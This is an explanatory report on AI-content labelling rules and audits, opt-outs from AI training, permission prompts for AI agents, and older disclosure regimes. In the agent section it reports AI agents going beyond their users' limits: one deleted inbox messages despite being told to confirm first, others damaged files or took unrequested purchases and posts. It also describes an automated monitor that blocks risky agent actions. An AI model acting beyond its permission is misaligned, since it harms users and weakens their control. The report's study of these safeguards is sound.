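Survey participants have a reason to look for signs of fakery that people scrolling on a phone usually lack. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told their participants that the task was to identify false claims, and explained the labels to those who would see them. The German participants had to say twelve times in a row whether an event had really happened. Someone scrolling through a feed is more likely to wonder whether a post is interesting. In the American experiments, each person saw only one post, yet some said they hadn't noticed the small banner under the image at first. Many more people would probably miss it on a crowded feed.

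People also see labels in their feeds for months, whereas the German participants saw at most three and the Americans saw one. A ten-minute survey is too short to show how the effect on belief changes with repetition. If people get used to AI labels as they do to security warnings, the effect will fade, possibly faster if most labels appear on harmless pictures, because users would learn that the label rarely signals anything important. But if the labels are accurate, users could come to trust them more over time, which would make the labels more influential.

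Pawelczyk and colleagues blurred the account names and left out likes and comments so that only the label could explain a difference between groups. This also removed much of what people use to judge a post on a real feed. A label might have little effect on a picture with 20,000 likes from a trusted friend, or it might have more effect there, because the viewer would otherwise have had no doubts.

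Older people, who may need labels most, are largely missing from the samples. The average age in the German experiment was 31, and only four of the 877 participants were 65 or over. Older participants tended to find the fakes more believable. The experiment found no clear sign that labels worked differently for them, but with so few older people it was unlikely to detect a difference.

Researchers also know which of their images are fake, while platforms often don't. To study labelling mistakes, Höltervennhoff and colleagues gave one group of participants faulty labels, with a third of the human-made images marked as AI-generated and a third of the AI-made ones unmarked. They had earlier discussed such errors with 18 people in focus groups. Many said they would lose confidence in the labels if they found mistakes, though some would tolerate a few. Half worried more about unlabelled AI images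 than about real photographs labelled as AI. But one group pointed out that a wrong label on a historical photograph could lead people to question whether the Holocaust happened.

Experiments on AI labels keep the posts the same, change only the label, and measure how viewers respond. On most platforms, though, the person who uploads an AI-made picture has to declare it. If a label makes a picture less believable, anyone who wants to deceive has a reason not to declare it. The labels people see therefore depend partly on how uploaders respond to the prospect of having their pictures labelled, which these experiments don't measure.

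## AI labels on real platforms

Whether a deepfake on social media gets a label depends on the company behind the AI tool, the person who uploads it and the platform. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) searched four large platforms at the end of August 2026 for subjects such as war and politicians. Only a third of the deepfakes they identified had a label. Labelling a third probably lowers overall belief in deepfakes a little, but much less than labelling all of them would.

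### Who must mark and who must label

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark what their systems generate, whoever is using them, and to offer a way to detect the marking. Article 50(4) requires deployers, the organisations and professionals who use an AI system, to label deepfakes visibly. Deployers can't rely on the provider's hidden marking for this, because viewers would need software to see it.

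The legal definition of a deepfake is broader than the everyday one. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the person or event shown doesn't have to be real but must be plausible, so a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't count. An advertisement can count if AI makes the product look better than it is. Obvious satire and art need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. Deployers must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

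Under the AI Act, private individuals don't have to label what they make with AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission's examples include people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. An influencer who regularly earns money from posts counts as a professional and must label deepfakes. Someone who fakes a video of a riot to annoy strangers doesn't have to label it, although other laws may apply.

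Platforms aren't deployers of what their users upload, so the Commission can only encourage them to preserve marks and labels. Their main duties come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health. The DSA lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one possible measure, but platforms may choose other reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. When a private person posts a deepfake, the AI system's provider must have marked the file, but the law doesn't strictly require anyone to show viewers a label.

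When these duties took effect on 2 August 2026, providers of generative AI systems already on the market got four more months to add machine-readable marking. Jarovsky reports that this grace period expired on 2 December. There seems to be no public count yet of the providers that met the deadline, but many had started early. In September, Rijsbosch and colleagues generated 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools and found machine-readable signals in 15 of them. The other two, both from Luma, had only a visible watermark.

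### The code of practice

Since June 2026, companies have been able to show that they comply with the law by signing the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Those that don't sign must follow the same law, but have to show that their own measures are adequate.

The part for providers usually requires at least two layers of marking, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). One layer is typically signed metadata, information stored alongside the picture in the file, which is easy to read but also easy to remove. The other is an invisible watermark in the picture itself. The researchers' tools detected both metadata and a watermark in only four of the 17 test files, though some companies may use watermarks that those tools can't read.

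Platforms also find watermarks hard to read because each company has its own detector. By 2 February 2027, providers that follow the code must make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service, so that nobody has to run each one separately.

The code provides three optional EU icons for deployers. User tests in several member states found that versions with a word on them, such as "modified", were easier to notice and understand. The label must be recognisable at once, without a click, and is normally part of the picture itself. Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that the code also encourages providers to add a function that lets users put a visible label on what they have just made. This would make labelling easier for people willing to do it.

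By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, 103 of them for marking and 219 for labelling, according to the European Commission's list (2026). Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the part on marking, but Meta did not sign the part on labelling. The list doesn't include TikTok, its parent company ByteDance, X or xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. The test files from Grok had marks even though xAI had not signed. The signatories for labelling include many small firms, advertising agencies and news sites, along with a few large companies such as Lufthansa. These organisations have reputations to protect and were not the most likely source of anonymous political fakes.

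### China's rules for users and platforms

China places firm duties on the two groups that EU law treats most lightly. The central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which took effect on 1 September 2025, require users who post AI-generated content to declare it and label it with the platform's tools, with no exception for private individuals. They also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter or hide a label.

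Platforms must check the metadata of uploaded files and choose a label according to the evidence. If the metadata shows that AI made the content, the platform must say so. If the metadata doesn't show this but the uploader declares the use of AI, the platform must say that the content might be AI-generated. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform detects traces of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI-generated content. The platform must then add its own details to the file so that the next platform can find them.

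This system also has gaps. AI companies may give users a copy without a visible label if they first explain the user's duty to label it, and they must keep a record for at least six months. A user could then remove the metadata and not declare that the content is AI-generated, which would leave it unlabeled unless the platform detected traces of AI generation.

Independent evidence on how well China's system works is scarce. Rijsbosch and colleagues review earlier labelling audits, none of which counted labels on a platform in mainland China. Chinese platforms may label a larger share of AI content than platforms in Europe do, because China's labelling duties are stricter, but without such a count this is only a reasonable guess.

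### How many deepfakes had a label

Rijsbosch and colleagues audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, using new accounts so that past browsing wouldn't affect the results. They searched for 15 words linked to risks that the DSA tells platforms to reduce, such as "war", "migrants" and "politician", and five words about AI, such as "deepfake". They collected 150 posts per word on each platform. After they removed duplicates, posts from before late August 2023 and some posts with several pictures or videos, 10,722 posts remained.

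The researchers then randomly sampled 500 posts, 125 from each platform. Of these, 400 came from the searches on risky subjects and 100 from the searches about AI. At least two researchers examined each post for clear signs of AI or other manipulation, then applied the Commission's definition of a deepfake. They tried to judge each post as a viewer with little digital experience would after watching it once at normal speed, and they resolved disagreements by discussion.

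The researchers found 75 deepfakes. The searches on risky subjects returned 43 of them, and 14 of those (33%) had an AI label. The paper's summary calls these labels "platform-applied", but the count appears to include labels that uploaders added with the platform's own tool. Labels were much more common on AI content from the searches about AI. The researchers suggest that people who write "AI" in a caption may be more willing to label the post, or less likely to remove the hidden marks.

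The sample had only 43 deepfakes, so the true share with a label could be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The measured share also depends on the choice of search words, so it doesn't describe each platform as a whole. Deepfakes were also hard to identify, and before discussion, pairs of researchers agreed on whether a post was one about 84% of the time.

The researchers may also have missed the most convincing fakes, because they counted a post as manipulated only if they saw clear signs. If the fakes they missed came mostly from people who hide their use of AI, the true coverage is below 33%. It could also be higher, because five posts in which the researchers had found no clear signs turned out to have an AI label.

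The audit also doesn't show that two-thirds of the uploaders broke the law. Many posts dated from before 2 August, and the AI Act doesn't require labels on deepfakes made before then. Other uploaders were probably private individuals. The researchers say they did not assess legal compliance.

Of 141 posts with AI-generated or computer-rendered content, 31 disclosed AI in the picture itself, through a watermark or added text. In 14 of these, the disclosure was only a small Google Gemini symbol in the corner, which means nothing to viewers who don't recognise it.

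The table shows how often the platforms' own labels appeared in the full set of 10,722 posts and how each platform treated the test files.

| Platform | Labelled posts, risky subjects | Labelled posts, AI searches | Labels visible without opening the description | Test uploads labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 19% | 74% | 60% | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 11% | 50% | 100% | 10 of 17 |
| X | 1% | 18% | 100% | 7 of 17 |
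| YouTube | 5% | 33% | 82% | 5 of 8 |

The test uploads are a fairer comparison of the platforms than the first two columns, because Instagram, TikTok and X all received the same files. Those columns can't show which platform labels best, since nobody knows how much AI content each one had. X might label very little of its AI content or have less of it.

### What happened to files with hidden marks

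For the upload test, the researchers asked each tool for a hyperrealistic image or video of a person walking down the street. On 21 September 2026, they posted the files from an empty account on each platform without declaring that AI had made them, and checked for labels 24 hours later. They posted only the videos to YouTube. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

The platforms labelled 34 of the 52 uploads that carried machine-readable marks (65%). This count excludes Luma's files, which had none. The other 18 uploads got no label, even though nobody had tried to remove the marks. Even if every provider complied with Article 50(2), viewers would still see many AI-generated uploads without a label.

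The misses had no obvious technical explanation. TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, an industry standard for recording where a file came from, but it labelled neither of the OpenAI files, which both had this metadata. YouTube also says it reads C2PA metadata, but it missed the videos from OpenAI and Grok. Only Gemini's files were labelled on every platform. Instagram labelled Luma's image and YouTube labelled Luma's video, so both platforms probably have ways to recognise AI content without hidden marks. Testing 17 files with one account per platform is not enough to estimate precise rates, but the results show that detection is inconsistent.

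The platforms also removed most of the original metadata from the researchers' own posts when they downloaded them, although OpenAI's and Google's verification tools could still recognise their companies' signals. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the file. Someone who saves a labelled fake from one platform and posts it on another may therefore remove the evidence unintentionally. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve AI marks, and its DSA guidelines on elections recommend that labels stay on content when people reshare it.

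Labelling seems to be improving. In an earlier upload test from 2026, the publication Indicator found that YouTube labelled about half of the AI files, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%. In the September test, the figures were 63% for YouTube, 59% for TikTok and 82% for Instagram. The two tests used different files, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the rise on Instagram is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

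Platforms also rely less on uploaders to label AI content than they used to. In August 2025, the research group AI Forensics studied TikTok accounts that used AI agents to produce content, and found that TikTok itself had labelled only 1% of their posts. In the 2026 audit, platforms had added roughly 60% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok. YouTube introduced a new detection system in May 2026, and labels were much more common on videos uploaded from July onwards. Growth in AI content could explain part of that increase.

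### Views, likes and the cost of admitting AI use

The 59 deepfakes in the audit with view counts had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million. Some of them came from the searches about AI. Platforms tend to recommend popular posts, so a typical deepfake probably gets far fewer views.

The view counts can't show whether a label reduces a post's views. Even comparing labelled and unlabelled posts would be misleading, because people who label their videos may make different videos from those who don't. Experiments avoid this problem. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, one by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer and one by Carney, Riveros and Tully, as evidence that engagement can decline when content has an AI label. In most of the survey experiments on sharing, by contrast, the plain "AI-generated" label had little effect. This may be because people like a post partly out of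 respect for the skill or effort behind it, which matters less when they decide whether to share news.

A platform could measure an AI label's effect by hiding it from a random half of viewers and comparing the two groups' views, likes and shares, but none seems to have published such a test.

Creators may also worry that platforms will show labelled posts to fewer people. In Instagram's reports under the DSA, 99.97% of moderation decisions on content tagged as synthetic media removed the content or reduced its reach. But these reports cover content that Instagram had decided to act against, so they don't show that an ordinary AI label reduces a post's reach.

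Disclosing AI use can reduce trust in the person as well as interest in the post. In 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann (2025, *The Transparency Dilemma*) found that people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who didn't. The experiments covered professors, managers, analysts and designers, among others. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a legal duty to disclose doesn't prevent the loss.

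However, people lost even more trust when someone else exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. Whether hiding it is the better choice therefore depends on the risk of exposure. Suppose that a creator loses 10 points of trust by admitting AI use, 20 by being exposed, and none by hiding it successfully (invented figures). Hiding it is then better if the chance of exposure is below 50%. In the upload test, platforms labelled 61% of files whose makers had not disclosed AI use, which would make disclosure the better choice. But a creator who removes the metadata first can probably bring the chance of exposure well below 50%.

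Automatic detection could therefore make voluntary labelling more common, if creators see that the label will probably appear anyway. But the trust experiments behind this reasoning were mostly about people at work, and followers of an account that posts AI cats may not mind. The reasoning also doesn't apply to people who set out to deceive.

Platforms' rules do little to counter these incentives. X doesn't explicitly require uploaders to label AI content, and Instagram requires labels on realistic video and audio but not on still images. A company that posts an unlabeled deepfake photograph on Instagram can follow the platform's rule and still break the AI Act.

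### What labelling a third of deepfakes achieves

The audit's coverage figure makes it possible to estimate the overall effect of labels on belief. With the effects from the experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues (−0.27 standard deviations for labelled fakes and roughly +0.056 for unlabelled images), the average change across all deepfakes at 33% coverage is:

0.33 × (−0.27) + 0.67 × 0.056 ≈ −0.05

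Labelling a third of deepfakes lowers average belief in deepfakes by only 0.05 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 0.27 reduction that labelling all of them would achieve. The share is less than a third because people trust the unlabelled deepfakes more, which cancels part of the labels' effect.

Labels would backfire if coverage were below about 17%. The audit found 33% coverage, but this differed between platforms. In the searches on risky subjects, the share of AI content and deepfakes with some form of disclosure ranged from 20% to 50% across the four platforms. The average change would be −0.01 at 20% coverage, which is practically nothing, and −0.11 at 50%.

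AI labels are less useful when viewers don't see them. On Instagram, only 60% of AI labels were visible without opening the post's description. If that were also true of labels on deepfakes, and a third of deepfakes were labelled, 20% of deepfakes would have a label visible without that extra step.

These calculations combine label coverage from searches on four platforms, which included many videos, with effects from a German survey experiment that used still images. The extra trust in unlabelled fakes is especially uncertain and may vary with coverage. If it were zero, labelling a third of deepfakes would lower average belief in them by 0.09, and no level of coverage would raise average belief.

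The calculation also counts every deepfake equally, although the average number of views in the audit was 50 times the median. A few very popular posts must account for most of the views, so labelling those matters most. A platform whose staff checked only its most viewed posts on risky subjects might reach more viewers with labels than one that labelled a third of all deepfakes at random.

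## Consent to AI training and permissions for AI agents

Unlike AI labels, two newer kinds of prompt require users to make a decision. One asks whether a company may train its AI on a person's chats or posts. The other asks whether an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, may take a particular step, such as running a command, sending an email or buying something. Companies usually treat no answer to the training question as consent, and they haven't published how many people refuse. Software developers approve nearly all of agents' requests, and in one large test people approved most of the dangerous ones.

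### Training unless the user objects

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined 28 policies and help pages from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. The evidence was weakest for Amazon, because its privacy policy didn't mention AI training and the researchers relied on a notice inside the chatbot.

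Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI offered a way to opt out of training. Meta gave no clear one, and the paper is inconsistent about Google, listing an opt-out in its table but no clear route to one in its text. Companies generally don't train on business customers' data by default. OpenAI, for example, does so only if the organisation opts in. Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they agreed, and Microsoft said it didn't train on those of logged-in users under 18. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI didn't set out a separate approach for teenagers, so King and colleagues infer that these companies probably used teenagers' chats by default.

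Three companies that introduced or extended such training in 2025 show how much the route to refusal can vary.

| | Meta, EU | Anthropic | LinkedIn, EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Adults' public posts and their chats with Meta AI | New or resumed chats and coding sessions | Profiles, posts, CVs and public activity |
| Default | Training goes ahead unless the user objects | Switch set to "On", but users had to answer by 8 October 2025 | Setting switched on |
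| Actions needed to refuse | 8 | 2 (1 to accept) | About 5 |
| Retention | As long as Meta needs the data | Five years, or 30 days for those who refuse | Data from before a refusal stays in training |

The count for Meta, which applies to people who start from their profile, comes from a study described in PPC Land's *Meta drops Instagram AI tagging tool*. The study also found that eight of ten apps included users by default. People who opened Meta's email in 2025 could follow a link, check their address and submit the form, according to ITdaily's *Meta Uses Your Data for AI Training*. The form takes no more than a minute, according to Digi.no's *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (2026). The Norwegian data protection authority reports that Meta has said it accepts every objection, with or without a reason. Finding out that the form exists is harder. The form also isn't available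 everywhere. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, didn't see the option from an American location.

Wheeler (2025) explains in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Anthropic had previously trained on chats only if users switched this on. Its new pop-up had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch for training that was already on, according to ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*. Refusing took only one more click than accepting, but users had to notice the switch first. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) explains that people could change their answer later and that the company wouldn't train on deleted chats. However, users could not allow training without also agreeing to have their chats stored for five years.

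LinkedIn put the switch for opting out of AI training in its privacy settings, under "Data for Generative AI Improvement" (TechRadar's *LinkedIn set to expand AI training on user profiles*). Users who never opened that page remained opted in. Opting out applies only to data collected afterwards (TechRadar's *LinkedIn set to start to train its AI on member profiles*), so those who found the switch late had already contributed data.

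### What regulators and courts did

Meta and LinkedIn rely on "legitimate interest", a ground in the GDPR that lets a company use personal data without consent if its interests outweigh those of the people concerned. Tobias Judin of Norway's data protection authority told Digi.no that companies should normally get people's consent before training AI on their personal data. He said an opt-out may be enough if the data is less sensitive or the purpose is important. Meta says an opt-out is enough in its case.

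Regulators have so far improved the opt-outs but not changed the default. Meta paused its plans in June 2024 after Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) raised concerns. Before training began on 27 May 2025, Meta simplified its objection form, made it work inside its apps and gave people longer notice, according to the DPC (2025). LinkedIn agreed to use less data and do more to exclude people under 18 (Law Society of Ireland's *DPC concerns prompt LinkedIn AI changes* (2025)). Britain's ICO welcomed a simpler LinkedIn opt-out in a 2025 update to *Our statement on changes to LinkedIn AI data policy* (2024). The Dutch authority had objected to the default itself, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. No regulator seems to have published a decision on Anthropic's pop-up.

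A German consumer group asked the Cologne Higher Regional Court to stop Meta's AI training. The court refused four days before the training was due to start, after a preliminary review found no breach of the GDPR (Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*). A complaint in Ireland was still open in November 2026, but a change in EU law may settle the matter first. In October 2026, member states approved a text that would generally treat the use of personal data for AI as a legitimate interest, according to noyb (2026), a privacy group that opposes the change. People would keep a right to object in some cases. If the text becomes law, the objection form will matter more, because companies will have even less need to ask for consent.

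Publicity and lawsuits can work faster than individual refusals. Cole reports that in October 2026 Meta announced commercial terms that would let it train on websites connected to business accounts. After a backlash, it postponed them and removed the word "train", though the terms still allowed broad use of the content. Several Norwegian news organisations then won a court order against the change, pending a final ruling on whether the change is lawful. Most businesses covered by the order probably never read the terms.

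### How many people refuse

None of the three companies appears to have published its refusal rate. Meta confirms objections by email, so it could easily count them. Irish regulators required Meta and LinkedIn to report on their safeguards, but neither report seems to be public. Anthropic's figures would be especially useful because it has asked for the same permission with the switch initially off and with it initially on.

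Nobody seems to have published an experiment on the default setting for AI training either. Pre-ticked boxes made a very large difference on cookie banners, and a default probably works in the same direction here. The effect could be much larger or smaller, because people may care more about their chatbot conversations than about cookies.

The closest evidence is a survey of 1,000 German Meta users that noyb (2025) commissioned from the Gallup Institute. Only 7% wanted Meta to train AI on their data, and 27% had never heard of the plan. Even if everyone in the 7% belonged to the 27%, a fifth of users would have had their posts included without wanting it and without knowing there was anything to refuse:

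27% − 7% = 20%

Noyb was preparing for possible legal action against Meta, so it had an interest in a low figure, and some of the other 93% may not have minded. It is harder to dismiss the finding that only 40% of Instagram users remembered the in-app notification and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Some people may have read the email and forgotten it, but a notice that most people can't recall a few months later is a weak basis for treating silence as agreement.

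Even a successful objection through Meta's form covers only what users post themselves, so a photograph posted by a friend stays in the training data unless the friend objects too. Judin considers it almost impossible for users to be sure that Meta isn't using their data, even after they delete their accounts. People without an account can object, but must give more details and supporting documents (Datenschutz Hamburg's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025)).

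### How often people approve what an agent asks

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask before it ran most commands. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are routine and approving them is correct, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks. They were evidently reading these plans, though they may have rejected many because they wanted something different rather than because they saw a danger.

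A better test of permission prompts is whether people refuse a dangerous request. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and secretly replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing the requests, so it had a stake in the outcome. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and the early studies of certificate warnings suggest that this makes people less careful. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like the habituation seen with security warnings, although testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands when their own work was at risk,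 they would still miss more than half.

Developers describe themselves as more attentive. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

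The volunteers were recruited through professional contacts and social media, so they may not be typical, and they were describing their own diligence. Their other answers are more specific and more believable. About three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and nearly two-thirds said they do so when a request is unexpected. People seem to reserve their attention for requests that look risky or unusual, which works only if the dangerous request looks different from the rest.

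Consent prompts for AI agents often don't change anything for users. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a request that didn't make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking permission. The collection includes only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how risky either choice is.

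### Why more requests make each approval mean less

An approval is useful as a safeguard if approved actions are safer than actions nobody has checked. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous (an invented figure), and that users approve 97% of all requests but catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones. They approve 970 requests, of which 8.6 are dangerous:

Before approval: 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1%

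After approval: 8.6 ÷ 970 ≈ 0.9%

The approvals have caused 1,000 interruptions and removed hardly any of the risk. They may even do harm if a company later cites the click as proof that the user accepted the consequences.

Adding requests about harmless actions makes this worse. Dangerous requests become a smaller share, so a user who clicks "allow" without reading is right more often and has less reason to start reading. Many users eventually turn the requests off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or told it not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed. Frequent requests can therefore leave people with less control than a few well-chosen ones would.

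### Asking less often

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks each action. This system allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. After a block, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

In the test with 1,053 commands, the automated check blocked 937 (89%). The testers stopped only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, the company found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have given the two modes different work. Auto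 mode probably protects most developers better than manual approval, but it also lets the company that makes the agent decide what counts as risky, and users learn less about what the agent is doing.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, commercial products often make users choose between tedious manual approval and automated decisions they can't see into or control. One alternative is to let users set limits in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 Americans who didn't work in software.

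Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. A second group reviewed only the actions that an AI model flagged as doubtful, which included all seven unrequested ones. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The table shows how often the first and third groups approved each unrequested action when the agent asked.

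| Unrequested action | Asked every time | Asked under own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

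People who set their own rules blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on every action and 54% in the group with the AI model. The main reason is that they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision for later. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

The approval rates were higher partly because people who chose "never" for private messages didn't see that request, but that can't explain why the group blocked less overall. Yan also recruited some participants for the rules group only, after the random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Few people would object to some unrequested actions, such as a call that confirms their flight.

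The group that saw every request did much better than the coding testers, who let through 86% of the dangerous commands. Yan's participants had only 18 requests to answer, all in plain language, and more than a third of the requests were excessive, whereas developers see a long run of harmless commands in technical language. People may be able to judge requests when the requests are few, clear and often worth refusing, but the two studies differ too much to prove it.

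Limits also need something to enforce them. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete messages from her inbox. Software between the agent and its tools can block forbidden actions, but only if it recognises them, and Yan's version let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped.

Other designs try to apply users' answers to later requests. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a design with 16 people in which an approval also covers later requests within set limits. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied how people make permission decisions in order to predict their later choices. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since a system that learns from tired users would learn to approve everything. They recommend showing clearly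 which actions are hard to undo. Developers already rely on this distinction. One interviewee kept backups so that mistakes could be reversed, and 82% were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in an isolated environment. If an agent can undo an action, it can often act first and let the user check afterwards, which leaves users more attention for payments and permanent deletions.

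### When an agent answers for its user

An agent that books a flight will encounter cookie banners, pre-ticked boxes and terms of service. If it passes each one to the user, it saves them no effort. If it answers for them, the website records consent that the user may never have considered, which would be hard to call "specific" and "informed". But a user who has told an agent to refuse all optional tracking has made a clearer choice than most people make on a banner. The agent would then work like the single browser setting that Farronato and colleagues favoured. It could also read the whole privacy policy, which almost no one does.

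Such an instruction helps only if the agent can carry it out on a page designed to prevent that. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) measured how different agents performed when they encountered dark patterns, and it mentions another experiment that compared agents with people and with human-supervised agents. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) used agents to look for dark patterns in how Californian data brokers handle people's requests for their own data. It notes that agents can complete realistic tasks on many websites but remain vulnerable in several ways. For consent, researchers would also need to compare the agent's answers with what its user wanted, because an agent could avoid every dark pattern and still accept tracking that the user would have refused.

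Accepting terms of service is riskier than accepting cookies because it can commit a person to arbitration or an automatically renewing subscription. None of the four kinds of action in Yan's study covers agreeing to a contract, so an agent following those rules could accept a free trial's terms without asking, even if the user had chosen "ask" for all four.

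## Rules that changed behaviour and what AI rules could take from them

Restaurants, food companies and financial advisers had to disclose information to customers long before AI companies did. Most of these disclosure rules changed customers' choices only slightly, but some led businesses to change what they sold. AI rules could also aim to change what companies sell, or they could rely less on notices.

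### Restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, county inspectors began giving restaurants hygiene grades on standard cards to put in their windows. Inspectors had visited the same kitchens for years, but customers hadn't been able to see the results so easily.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection records with restaurants' tax data and hospital admissions. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A grade brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. They also estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5% and cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

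The hospital figure mattered most because inspectors might simply have become more lenient, whereas a fall in illness suggested that the kitchens really were cleaner. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that people cited the illness figure in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

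But Ho and colleagues found that the figure is unreliable. Jin and Leslie had used hospital data from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues used data from 1983 to 2009 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grade cards were introduced, with hospital admissions in Los Angeles peaking around 1994. Illness then fell across the region, including in counties that never introduced the cards. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to those counties, they got nearly the same estimated effect.

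In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) confirm that illness in Los Angeles fell compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles rule may also have improved hygiene nearby, which is possible but can't explain a decline that began years before the cards.

Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the inspection scores or the revenue. But without the illness result, the higher scores are weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens, because lenient inspectors could have produced them. The best-supported finding left is that customers respond to a grade in the window.

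### Calorie counts and changed recipes

Calorie labels have better evidence and a smaller effect. *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies, most of them in real restaurants, cafeterias or supermarkets. In the 16 randomised studies of what people chose, labels led people to select 1.8% fewer calories, or 11 fewer in an average 600-calorie meal. Labels may also lead people to eat 35 fewer calories, but that estimate is much less certain.

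The reduction in calories chosen has an effect size of only 0.06, well below the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues set as the smallest worthwhile effect for a chatbot warning. Yet Clarke and colleagues think it could matter for public health. Someone who ate one labelled meal a day and didn't make up the difference later would eat about 4,000 fewer calories a year. A chatbot notice with a tiny effect could also be worthwhile, but only if the effect recurs. At one US fast-food chain, the reduction shrank from 60 calories per purchase to 23 within a year, according to a study cited in *Energy labelling of alcoholic drinks*.

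Labels can affect the companies that print them much more than the people who read them. Since 2006, US food labels have had to state the amount of trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease. Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues (2019) pooled studies of food labelling in several countries and estimated that labelling cut the trans fat in products by about 64%, while consumers' calorie intake fell by less than 7%. Lawsuits, bad publicity and local bans also pushed companies to remove trans fat, so labelling probably didn't cause the whole reduction.

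A company may change a recipe even if few customers read the label. Suppose that a biscuit maker sells a million packets a year at a profit of 50 cents each, and that a new label drives away 2% of buyers:

1,000,000 × 2% × $0.50 = $10,000 a year

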